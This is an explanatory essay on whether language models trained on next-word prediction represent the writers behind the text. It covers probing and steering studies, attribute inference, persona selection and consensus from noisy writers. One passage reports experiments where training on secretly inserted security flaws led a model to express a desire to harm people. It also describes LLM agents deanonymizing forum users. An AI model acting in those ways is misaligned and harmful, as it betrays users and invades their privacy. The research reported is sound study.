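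The copying that Christiano describes is author modeling in the strongest sense, though the model need not copy any particular person's reasoning. His test would not completely isolate the effect of copying, because a model that writes out a forecaster's thoughts also gets more computation. It runs the whole network again for every token. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving the direct forecast an equal number of filler tokens. The test also works best on a base model, because reinforcement learning rewards steps that lead to the right answer whether or not a human would take them.

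Christiano also objects to the claim that the training task is harder than being human. He describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Playing this game perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense it is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random, without learning anything about encryption. The difficulty of perfect play is therefore very little evidence of what a player has learned if it is nowhere near perfect, and Christiano thinks GPTs are nowhere near the lowest possible loss. He adds that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task is probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task.

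### What a limited predictor would leave out

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, compares GPTs with human brains, which predict what the senses will report. The unlimited version of that task is about as hard as predicting the internet. For example, a physicist analyzing data from a particle collider is predicting the aggregate results of a very large number of collisions. In practice, both brains and GPTs have to divide limited computation among many predictions, which Kulveit calls a problem of cognitive economy.

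He applies this to human error by dividing errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that produced it. Suppose a schoolchild always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, and so writes 52 − 27 = 35. A model could memorize her wrong answers, but applying her faulty rule would take far fewer resources and would also predict her answers to problems she has not done yet. Here limited computation leads the model to think as the writer does, contrary to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

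Suppose another child makes random errors instead, subtracting correctly but writing a random wrong digit 5 percent of the time. A predictor that knows only this rate has an expected loss of about 0.45 bits per digit. Knowing exactly what distracted her, and when, could reduce the loss by no more than that, and this information isn't on the page. Kulveit puts "mongo" in the same class. He expects that a limited but smart predictor would put little effort into strings that a text introduces as random, and he compares predicting them to predicting lottery numbers.

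Despite these replies, Yudkowsky's claim that the task of predicting text keeps rewarding improvement past the human level still holds, and both Christiano and Kulveit accept it. That does not mean a real model improves by learning about writers, because it could reduce its loss by learning more physics or French spelling instead.

### The octopus and the missing intent

Christiano and Kulveit doubt that a model with limited resources would recover every detail of a writer's thoughts. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that even a model with unlimited data could not recover what a writer means from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. A listener who understands "Open the window!" works out that the speaker wants a particular window opened, using the words' conventional meanings, the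 situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. A language model receives only form, which for text means the marks on the page.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

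In small talk, the octopus may pass for B. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A supplies the meaning herself because she assumes that anyone who writes English sentences means something by them. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting the words to sticks and bears. They also gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

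Bender and Koller argue that however long the octopus listens, it cannot store a reply to every new intent people form about a changing world. But it would only need to store replies if it had no way of generalizing. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues that language models can memorize only a small fraction of their training data, so they have to guess the missing words some other way, and that this requires semantics. He also points out that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the internal geometry of models for two languages, without any translated examples. In his view, this would be impossible if the models had learned only which words follow which. Bender and Koller draw the opposite conclusion from a similar case, unsupervised machine translation. If it became accurate, they write, that might show that translation doesn't require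 understanding.

The octopus argument has been a poor forecast of how well models perform. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that current models converse fluently on almost any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. This success is weaker evidence against the argument itself, because the web contains far more advice about bears than two islanders would exchange, and because developers have trained these models further on human judgments, a kind of training that Bender and Koller's argument about pure form doesn't cover.

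Philosophers have two main replies. One is that words refer through a chain of use that goes back to the first naming of a thing, so a model that learned "coconut" from people in the chain could refer to coconuts without having seen any. Even if this is right, it doesn't help with author modeling, because a model could inherit a word's reference without any information about the intentions of the people who used it. Millière and Buckner note that on the philosopher Saul Kripke's original account, the speaker must also intend to use a name as others did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything.

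Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill give the other reply. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) summarizes their view that much of a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words. For example, "postage stamp" gets most of its meaning from its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and there is no object to point to for "justice". Text contains plenty of evidence about such relations. One difficulty, according to Millière and Buckner, is that correlations between words may not amount to the inferential relations that the theory requires.

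### Traces of intent in the form

Whether a predictor models authors is a narrower question than whether it understands meaning. An author model only has to carry information about the writer and affect the predictions, and Bender and Koller grant that whatever the octopus learned reflects the islanders' intents. The octopus might track whether B is being sarcastic, since that changes what he sends next, without knowing what a coconut is. Author modeling therefore depends on whether people's intents leave enough traces in the text for a predictor to use.

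Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that writers' aims leave one kind of trace in text under idealized conditions. They assume that writers want to be informative and don't waste words. Someone who has written "I have two cats" is then unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but might well continue with "One is orange". Roughly, their test compares the probability of a sentence y after x with the probability of y immediately after itself. If the two match, y is as redundant after x as it is when repeated, so x entails y. A perfect predictor's probabilities would therefore show which sentences entail which, but only because the writers were trying to inform without wasting words.

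Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* It detected entailment well above chance on all four general datasets, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, with entailed sentences more probable rather than less. To find out why, they measured how often people write sentences that the five preceding sentences already entail. The share ranged from 0.24 percent on Wikipedia to 1.88 percent in a collection of news articles. They estimated that the theory's ideal writers would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. Real writers repeat themselves for many reasons, for example when they explain something.

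The models' probabilities thus followed the habits of actual writers rather than the habits the theory assumes, and on the general datasets the models that predicted text better also did better on the reversed test. This supports the view that writers' purposes leave traces in text that a model can use. But entailment is a relation between sentences, and a model could learn it from the combined text of millions of writers without representing what any one of them was trying to do.

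### Which texts depend on their writers

Knowing about the writer helps a great deal in predicting arguments. After the first paragraph of an opinion piece on banning a weedkiller, the writer's position helps predict which studies she will cite, whether she will call the product a "poison", and how the piece will end. The writer's opinion also helps predict the text of a review. Sutskever told Huang that OpenAI once trained a small LSTM to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and that one of its neurons tracked whether the review was favorable.

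In fiction the writer matters even more, because the writer decides the facts. Sutskever's example is a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the criminal. A model could reason from the clues as a real detective would. But the novelist planted those clues, some of them to mislead, so a model that represented her aim to surprise the reader would assign a lower probability to the obvious suspect.

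Nearly all patent writers have the same aim, which is to claim as much as the examiner will allow. A model can learn this aim once for the whole genre. Because patents are so standardized, knowing the genre helps it predict the text more than knowing the writer would, so it needs to infer little about who drafted a particular patent.

Some other texts can be predicted without modeling the writer's mind. To predict a tide table, it helps to know its layout and how the moon moves. A program writes a weather station's log, printing the time, temperature and rainfall in a fixed order. People drafted software licenses and cookie notices, but after a few words a model can recognize the document and complete it from memory, regardless of who pasted it into the page.

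A language model writes text by assigning a probability to each possible next token and drawing one at random. Without access to the random draws, no predictor can do better on average than to match those probabilities, so Yudkowsky's asymmetry between writer and predictor mostly disappears. The remaining asymmetry is the prompt, which may be missing from the published text. If somebody asked for a cheerful product description of a weedkiller and published only the result, her request is a latent variable, and inferring it improves prediction. Machine-written pages therefore still reflect some human intent, though usually much less than a page that a person composed word by word.

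### Bits saved and computation spent

A rough calculation illustrates Kulveit's argument. Tracking a feature of the writer lowers the average loss by the share of tokens that the feature affects, multiplied by the bits saved on each. If a writer's attitude to her subject affects one token in 1,000, and tracking it saves 1 bit each time, the average loss falls by 0.001 bits. If someone invents a word like "mongo" once in every 100 million tokens, raising its probability from one in a million to 20 percent saves about 18 bits each time, but lowers the average loss by less than 0.0000002 bits. Tracking the attitude lowers the loss by more than 5,000 times as much, and the attitude is also far easier to infer.

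The resources needed to model a feature of the writer are harder to quantify. Training doesn't directly penalize a model for computation. But a network has a fixed number of layers and activations, so whatever it uses to track one feature is to some extent unavailable for others. Training also has to find the computation through many small adjustments, each of which should reduce the loss a little. The tally in the yes-or-no questionnaire takes almost no computation and cuts the loss by about half. Factoring the product of two very long primes would save hundreds of bits on a single line, but it would take more computation than any network could perform. Inferring a writer's political views probably falls between these two, and it is more worthwhile in long texts, because the model can use what it inferred on every later page.

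The pressure to model a feature of the writer therefore grows with the bits it saves and shrinks with the computation it requires. A larger network should model more about the writer than a small one does, because it has more capacity, and once it has learned the features that take little computation, it can only save more bits by learning those that take more.

The training loss does not weight words by how much they matter to people. Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, points out that a reader of "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of" thinks of the country, but the loss gives equal weight to predicting "capital" after "the". The same is true of facts about the writer. Knowing that a diarist spells "colour" with a "u" may reduce a model's total loss over a year of entries more than knowing why she took up gardening, if she mentions her reasons only once.

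## What do trained models represent about the people behind the text?

A trained model should carry information about a feature of the writer if tracking that feature saves enough bits to justify the computation. Researchers have looked for such information in many models, but for most features they have shown only that a probe can decode the feature from the activations or that the model can identify it when prompted. For a few features, they have also shown that changing the activations changes the predictions, and only these meet the full definition of an author model.

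### The sentiment neuron

An early example is the LSTM that Sutskever described to Huang. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained it for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews. They fitted classifiers to its 4,096 units and found that one unit held nearly all of the network's information about whether a review was favorable. A threshold on that unit correctly classified 92.3 percent of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier that used every unit. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated reviews with the corresponding sentiment, although some negative ones contained positive sentences.

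The unit therefore affects predictions, but it tracks the sentiment of the current passage, which may differ from the reviewer's overall opinion. If a review praises the packaging and then condemns the product, the unit could move from positive to negative even though the reviewer disliked the product all along.

### A chess model and its players

Chess allows a stricter test than reviews do, because the rules determine the position after every move and the players' ratings are on record. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million games people played on the website Lichess. Each game was a string of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned to predict the next character. Karvonen gave them no rules and no picture of the board. The players are in effect the text's authors,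 and the board is the world it describes.

The larger network had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, which has an Elo rating of about 1300. Each of 100 sampled games had diverged from every training game by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying games from memory.

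To test for a world model, Karvonen trained a linear probe for each of the 64 squares to predict which piece, if any, stood there. On 10,000 held-out games, the probes classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly. Probes on a network of the same design with random weights classified 74.7 percent correctly. The comparison is necessary because even an untrained network passes on some information from its input, and because a probe can score fairly well by predicting that a square is empty.

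Karvonen then looked for a representation of the players' skill. His first probe estimated White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35, and was off by 150 points on average. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215 points. He therefore switched to sorting players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, an easier task with a clearer baseline. The probe on the trained network was right 90.5 percent of the time, against 69.3 percent for the untrained one. Probes for skill on untrained networks became more accurate in deeper layers, and Karvonen had no explanation for this.

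The board probes did best at layer 12 of 16, while the skill probes did best at the last layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the board and a range of possible moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that this estimate then influences the choice of move. The layer results are consistent with this but don't prove it.

### Editing the board and the players

To test whether the network uses these representations, Karvonen edited the activations. For the board, he picked a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for a pawn on that square, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the network used this representation to choose its moves, its next moves should be legal on a board without the pawn. He tried this on 5,000 positions and sampled five moves from each. The edit raised the share of moves that were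 legal on the altered board from 40.5 percent to 92 percent. It also made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct.

For skill, he used the difference between the networks' average activations on 2,000 games each by strong and weak players. He then had the networks play Stockfish with this difference added to their activations, subtracted from them, or not applied. Half of the tests began with 20 random moves, and the rest began normally. The table gives the percentage of games won, counting a draw as half a win.

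| Network and opening | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal opening | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, random opening | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal opening | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, random opening | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Adding skill helped only slightly after a normal opening. Karvonen suggests that there was little room for improvement, because the average rating in the training data, 1690, was already above the network's ability. After an opening of 20 random moves, adding skill multiplied the larger network's wins by 2.6. He argues that random moves look like the work of bad players, so the network predicts more bad moves. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

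A program built to win would look for the best move regardless of who had played the earlier ones. Karvonen's network seems instead to continue the game as its apparent players would. It plays badly after random openings, and the strangeness of the resulting positions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding a direction derived from ordinary games between strong and weak players restored much of its ability.

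The losses after subtracting skill are weaker evidence, since almost any damage to a network will make it lose. Karvonen kept the edits small enough that over 98 percent of moves remained legal, which rules out the crudest damage and suggests that one can change the network's estimate of the players while leaving most of its knowledge of the board intact. However, he did not report the effect of adding random directions of the same size. He also measured wins, not prediction loss, so the experiment shows that information about skill affects the predictions, but it doesn't show how many bits that information saves on human games.

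Later work on the chess networks has mostly studied how they represent the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many of the features only detected particular characters. Others responded to a knight on f3, or to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. The researchers scored the dictionaries against a list of board properties that did not include the players' skill, so whether skill has its own feature is still unknown.

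A network's accuracy at tracking the board in human chess games may partly reflect knowledge of how people play. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained new networks to report the exact position after each move. Accuracy on human games largely leveled off at about 18 million parameters, but accuracy on games of random legal moves still differed between network designs at more than twice that size. People reach some positions far more often than others, and a network can exploit this without fully learning the rules.

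### Guessing age, place and identity

Language models trained on ordinary text can infer a lot about writers when asked. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter was from Melbourne, where drivers make this maneuver.

"Beyond Memorization" (Staab et al., 2023) tested nine models on 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. The models had to infer eight attributes of the people who wrote the comments, including age, sex, income, occupation and place of birth. The highest accuracy was about 85 percent for the first guess and 95 percent when any of the first three guesses could be correct. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorized the comments, and found only a few common quotations and web addresses.

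This study scored the models against the researchers' own judgments. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles, could see which forums the comments came from, and used search engines for the hardest cases. The models saw only the comments. The 85 percent therefore measures how often a model agreed with a careful reader who had more information, not how often it was right about the person. The researchers also rated how hard each attribute was to infer, and nearly three quarters of the 1,184 labels fell in the two easiest of five levels.

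The larger limitation is that the researchers asked for the attributes outright. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a prompt adapted from theirs. The prompt casts the model as an expert investigator and asks it to reason step by step about the text and the language before making three guesses. A model might connect hook turns with Melbourne only when asked like this. Its answer shows that it knows enough to infer the commuter's city, but not that it assigns a higher probability to "tram" in her next comment.

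Authorship attribution may be closer to ordinary prediction. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a method that uses a language model to estimate how likely a disputed text is to belong with a candidate author's writings. Given one example from each of ten authors, Llama3-70B picked the right author about 85 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. If the estimates come from the probabilities the model assigns to the text itself, its predictions depend on whose writing came before. Even so, topic alone can be enough to identify an author, such as a blogger who always writes about sailing.

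Other systems name the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents with internet access re-identify pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News and participants in interviews for Anthropic. They also matched profiles between databases, using language models to extract identifying details, search for candidates and check the best matches. These methods rely on comparing what people disclose in different places, so they give little evidence about what a model infers while predicting a single text.

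A model can also succeed on typical writers by relying on stereotypes. Older people often write more formally, so a model can use formality as a proxy for age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on texts by writers of known age that go against this pattern, and found that the models misjudged the ages. It also recounts an experiment by Wyss and Overdorf in which a classifier had to attribute social-media posts to one of several candidates. When they removed the true author from the list, the classifier tended to choose someone from the author's demographic group.

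Such errors are compatible with author modeling, which also made prediction worse for the person who answered "yes" exactly half the time. But if a model's estimate of age varies only with formality, it is hard to say that the model represents age separately from style.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) decoded authors' personal attributes from the state that a recurrent language model carries forward as it reads. Using only this state, a probe estimated the ages of authors it had not seen with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. It also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than the baseline.

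The 300 authors in this experiment were invented characters. *SPARC* (2026), a paper about a corpus for inferring traits from speech, explains that language models playing these characters wrote the comments in the dataset. The models may have expressed a character's age more predictably than a real person would. The experiment also shows only that the attributes are decodable. Comparing the probe with a constant guess doesn't rule out that a simple count of the words would have done just as well, and nobody altered the state to see whether the predictions changed.

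### What a sender wants

Age and place are among the easier things to infer about a writer. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) looked for an intention instead. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its main experiments use artificial messages, but its controls address several ways a probe can mislead.

In each of Kwon's messages, someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants the model either to recognize the achievement or to evaluate the work. The two versions of a message end in the same words and differ only in the sentence before them, in which the sender either shows pride in the birdhouse or asks for blunt criticism. Kwon used 60 objects and eight wordings of each intent, and tested every probe on wordings not used to train it.

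The probe read the activations just before the model's reply. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, its accuracy was 1.00 at layer 24. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48, about chance, which shows the test wordings shared no telltale words with the training wordings. When Kwon shuffled the labels, the best probe at that layer reached 0.56. Accuracy at layer 6 was only 0.74, which suggests the network computes the intent over several layers. The probe also reached 1.00 on five other models.

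The probe might have been detecting requests, since only one of the two kinds of message contained an explicit request. Kwon therefore wrote versions in which the sender asked for either celebration or criticism. The probe still scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on four models, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

In a harder test, the sender only implied what she wanted. She mentioned either that the object was a birthday present for her mother, which suggests she wants appreciation, or that it was going in her portfolio, which suggests she wants scrutiny. The probe scored between 0.87 and 0.95 across the six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts. A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy was 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B, so warmth may explain a good part of the result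 for Llama.

The probe decoded the stated intent just as easily in base models, which is the finding most relevant to next-token prediction. It scored 0.99 on the base versions of both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the information was there before any training as an assistant. Kwon presents this as support for Andreas's claim that predictors represent the agent behind a text. The result supports the presence of the information, but Kwon ran all the steering experiments on assistants, so it does not show that the intent affects base models' predictions.

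The sender in these experiments is also addressing the model, not writing a document that the model has to continue. For a base model, a message and its reply form one document with two authors, and the first author's intent helps predict what the second will write. Kwon did not test the separate task of predicting what the sender herself would write next.

### Decoding an intent and acting on it

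Although the probe identified the sender's intent perfectly, Qwen2.5-3B's replies often did not reflect it. When the sender wanted recognition, 35 percent of replies still gave unrequested feedback. Intent did have some effect, because messages that asked for evaluation drew feedback more often, in 63 to 80 percent of cases across the models.

Kwon first tried to steer the model with the difference between the average activations for the two intents, as in the dandelion example. This failed at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate. A direction taken from a classifier's weights and applied at layer 30 raised the share of replies without unrequested feedback from 65 to 98 percent. None of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect. Steering clearly improved three of the six models. The other three already withheld unrequested feedback in 82 to 93 percent of replies,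 so they had less room to improve.

The steering was not very selective. On two Qwen models, it also reduced feedback that the sender had asked for, from 77 to 7 percent and from 80 to 12 percent. The direction may therefore only suppress feedback. Kwon responds that it is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it, and suggests that the steered intent overrides the sender's explicit request. Both explanations fit the drop in requested feedback, but the angle between the two directions is better evidence for Kwon's.

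In another test, the sender described a difficulty and wanted either a listener or a solution. The probe decoded this intent with an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 for word counts. But steering the models along random directions changed their replies as much as steering along the learned direction did, and nobody has shown that the models' representation of this intent influences what they write.

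A feature can be decodable without affecting the next word for several reasons. The probe may have found something that accompanies the feature, as formality accompanies age. The researcher may have edited the wrong layer. On Qwen2.5-3B, steering at layer 24 had almost no effect, but steering at layer 28 removed unrequested feedback entirely. Kwon reads this as a lag between representing an intent and using it, but acknowledges that the same lag is common for features that models do use. The model may also be keeping the information for later, as a good predictor keeps a tally through a coin-toss item. A failed edit at one point is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses a feature.

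### From many writers to one Assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose that a model trained as an assistant still works largely by predicting what a certain kind of speaker would say. They credit Andreas and several others with the general idea. On this view, a base model learns a distribution over personas, meaning the characters and kinds of speaker whose text it can predict. These include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Further training then shifts the probabilities toward a helpful persona called the Assistant.

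The proposed mechanism resembles the inference in the yes-or-no questionnaire, with training examples in place of answers. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1 percent probability that the Assistant is malicious. Developers then train it on a dialogue in which the Assistant secretly inserts a security flaw into a user's code. If a malicious programmer would do this half the time and an honest one 1 percent of the time, each such example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, and two examples raise the probability to about 96 percent. But if the user had asked for flawed code, say for a class on security, honest and malicious programmers would be about equally likely to write it, and the odds would hardly change.

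These numbers are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. Betley and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, trained a model to write insecure code for ordinary requests and found that it also expressed a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the user in the training prompts asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, stating for instance that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those names probably lives in that century, so the shift makes sense if training changed the model's estimate of who is speaking.

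This evidence comes from models' outputs, but Marks and colleagues also collect evidence from inside models. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that was active in models with this kind of broad misbehavior, and also on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening the feature made the misbehavior worse, and weakening it reduced the misbehavior. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations associated with being an AI assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. When they steered assistants away from the assistant end of this direction, the models seemed to stop identifying as AIs.

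In these cases, steering shows that the representations affect what the assistants write. The same representations are also active on text by or about people, which suggests that the assistants inherited them from learning to predict text. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, because representations inherited from human text could be easier for researchers to recognize than ones that arose in later training.

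The persona selection model allows for behavior that personas don't explain, for an Assistant that is not a single consistent character, and for failures of simulation. Marks and colleagues suggest that when an assistant states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the underlying model is trying to portray a competent person but lacks the ability. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any inhuman behavior could count as a failed attempt to portray a human.

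They also reject as somewhat too strong the view that further training only updates the probabilities of different writers. One of their experiments illustrates the difficulty. A user's message offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and breaks off just before giving the result. If heads means a probability puzzle and tails means planning to poison a city's water supply, the model continues the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The user is the author of the message and the Assistant's preferences have no bearing on the coin, so a model that kept its predictions of the user separate from its model of the Assistant should have continued to treat the coin as fair.

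## Can a learner that sees only text tell the facts from what writers believe?

The chess network could recover the board because the rules of chess determine the position after every move, whatever the players thought of it. Prose has no rules that determine the state of the world in this way. In Andreas's account of how people produce text, the world affects the words only through the writer's beliefs, so a learner that sees only the words has to work backward through those beliefs to infer the facts.

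### A limit set by what writers believe

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits how much such a learner can recover. Suppose the world W affects the writers' beliefs B, and the text U depends on the world only through those beliefs. Then

I(W; U) ≤ I(W; B),

where I is mutual information, measured in bits. The text cannot carry more information about the world than the beliefs do, and no amount of computation on the text can add any.

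For example, suppose that half of the yellow-flowered plants in a district are dandelions, and that the diarist identifies them correctly 80 percent of the time. Settling whether a plant is a dandelion takes 1 bit of information, and her belief carries only 0.28 bits. If 10 percent of her entries also state the opposite of what she believes, each entry carries 0.17 bits about the plant and 0.53 bits about her belief. Even a perfect reader would therefore learn more about her belief than about the plant.

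The limit is less strict than it sounds, because B covers the combined beliefs of all the writers. The diarist might call a plant a dandelion and mention that its stems branch, which dandelion stems don't do. A learner that has also read a field guide can use her true belief about the stems to correct her false belief about the name. A learner can also combine facts from two writers who never read each other and reach a conclusion that neither holds.

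### What disagreement reveals

When several people have described the same garden, a learner can use their disagreements to estimate how reliable each of them is, even if nobody knows the right answers. With only one description, it has little to check the writer against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked this out for patient records, which contain mistakes and often lack a certain diagnosis to compare them with. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes their model as one of noisy measurement. Each item has a true category, and each observer's report is random, with probabilities that depend on that category and the observer's own error rates.

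To fit such a model, the EM algorithm starts from a guess at the true categories and calculates how often each observer's reports differ from them. It then uses those error rates to weight the reports, which gives a better guess at the categories, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

A small case shows why this is possible. Suppose three writers answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions about plants, and half of the correct answers are "yes". Each writer is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two writers agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

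A learner that sees the answers but has no answer key can reverse this calculation. For a writer with accuracy a, let c = 2a − 1, which is 1 if the writer is always right and 0 if the writer tosses a coin. Writers 1 and 2 then agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2. If each pair among three writers agrees 68 percent of the time, the products c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃ are all 0.36. The values of c are then all 0.6 or all −0.6, so the writers' accuracy is either 0.8 or 0.2. Two writers would not be enough to narrow it down this far, because one might always be right and the other right 68 percent of the time.

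The answers alone can't rule out that the writers' accuracy is 0.2. Writers who are usually wrong produce the same text as writers who are usually right about a world in which every answer is reversed. The learner has to assume that people are right more often than not, or find other text that connects the answers to something it already knows. With that assumption, if all three writers say "yes", the probability that the answer is "yes" is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 0.985. If only two do, it is 0.8.

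Next-token prediction rewards this inference. After two writers have said "yes", the third will say "yes" with probability 0.76, but a learner that ignored the first two would still assign 0.5. A model can therefore learn something like an answer key without seeing one, because knowing the answers helps it predict what the next writer will say.

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed the same idea for anthropologists, who often don't know the answers to the questions they ask, such as the names of manioc plants. In their model, an informant knows the answers to a certain share of the questions and guesses the rest. For yes-or-no questions, this share is c.

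They tested the method by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. They estimated each student's competence solely from how well the students' answers agreed, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with estimates from the answer key. When they weighted the students' answers by competence, they recovered the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions. With only four students, two of whom knew little, they recovered 37.

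### Errors that everyone shares

The full group got only one question wrong. Most of the students said, incorrectly, that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton. Romney and colleagues concede that their method can never fully guard against such errors.

The method fails when writers share a mistake, because it assumes that people make mistakes independently. Suppose the three writers learned from the same schoolbook that the answer is "yes" when it is actually "no", and each repeats what they learned with their usual reliability of 0.8. If all three write "yes", the learner assigns that answer a probability of 0.985, just as it would if the answer were true. Adding more such writers makes this worse. If 24 out of 30 write "yes", the learner's odds in favor of the false answer are 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion to one.

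The answers would not reveal a shared error of this kind. If 5 percent of the questions have one, every pair of writers still agrees 68 percent of the time, and all the other statistics of the text stay the same. The writers' real accuracy is 77 percent, but the learner still estimates it at 80. The same text fits equally well with no shared errors and with shared errors on 20 percent of the questions, so a lower prediction loss can't help the learner choose between them.

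A learner can detect an error that only some of the writers share. Romney and colleagues check whether a single factor, competence, accounts for nearly all of the pattern of agreement. In the quiz, this factor was more than five times as large as the next. If half of the students had used a bad textbook, those students would have agreed with one another more often than expected from their competence, and the second factor would have been larger. If all of the students had used it, the check would have missed the error because there would have been no other group to compare them with.

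On many anthropological questions, a whole community can't be wrong. If everyone in a village calls a plant by a certain name, that is its name there. Whether the plant is a "weed" also depends partly on what the villagers think. But they could all be wrong about whether its roots damage the grass, because that doesn't depend on what they think.

### The consensus as a natural latent

The conditions for a natural latent give a more general way to see what a learner will extract from texts by many writers. *Natural Latents* calls the two conditions mediation and redundancy. For two bodies of text X₁ and X₂ and a latent variable Λ, they are:

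- mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), so the two texts are independent given Λ;
- redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

One writer's answer does not satisfy redundancy, because it leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the right answer. The paper handles a similar problem, estimating a die's bias from its rolls, by splitting 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500. Fifty writers can likewise form two groups of 25. If the writers share no errors, the majority in each group is wrong on fewer than one question in 2,000, so either group is enough to recover the answer. The right answer is then a natural latent, to a close approximation.

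Now suppose again that all fifty writers share a false belief on 5 percent of the questions. The consensus still meets both conditions, since either group reveals it and the writers depart from it independently. But the two groups are not independent given the fact, because they go wrong on the same questions. Neither group reveals the fact either, since about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about it remain however many people a learner reads.

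*Natural Latents* proves that a natural latent can be worked out from any other latent variable that makes the parts independent. So if two learners predict the writers equally well and each has such a variable, both have enough information to work out the consensus, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that either has the fact. This is another reason why agreement between two language models is weak evidence that a concept reflects the world.

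The outcome depends on what the parts of the data are. Suppose they are the fifty writers' texts, taken together, and the logs of two accurate instruments that measure the same quantity. The consensus no longer meets the mediation condition, because the two logs still match where the writers are wrong. Given the fact, the texts and the two logs are all independent of one another. Either log is enough to recover the fact, but the writers' texts are not.

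### Text that bypasses belief

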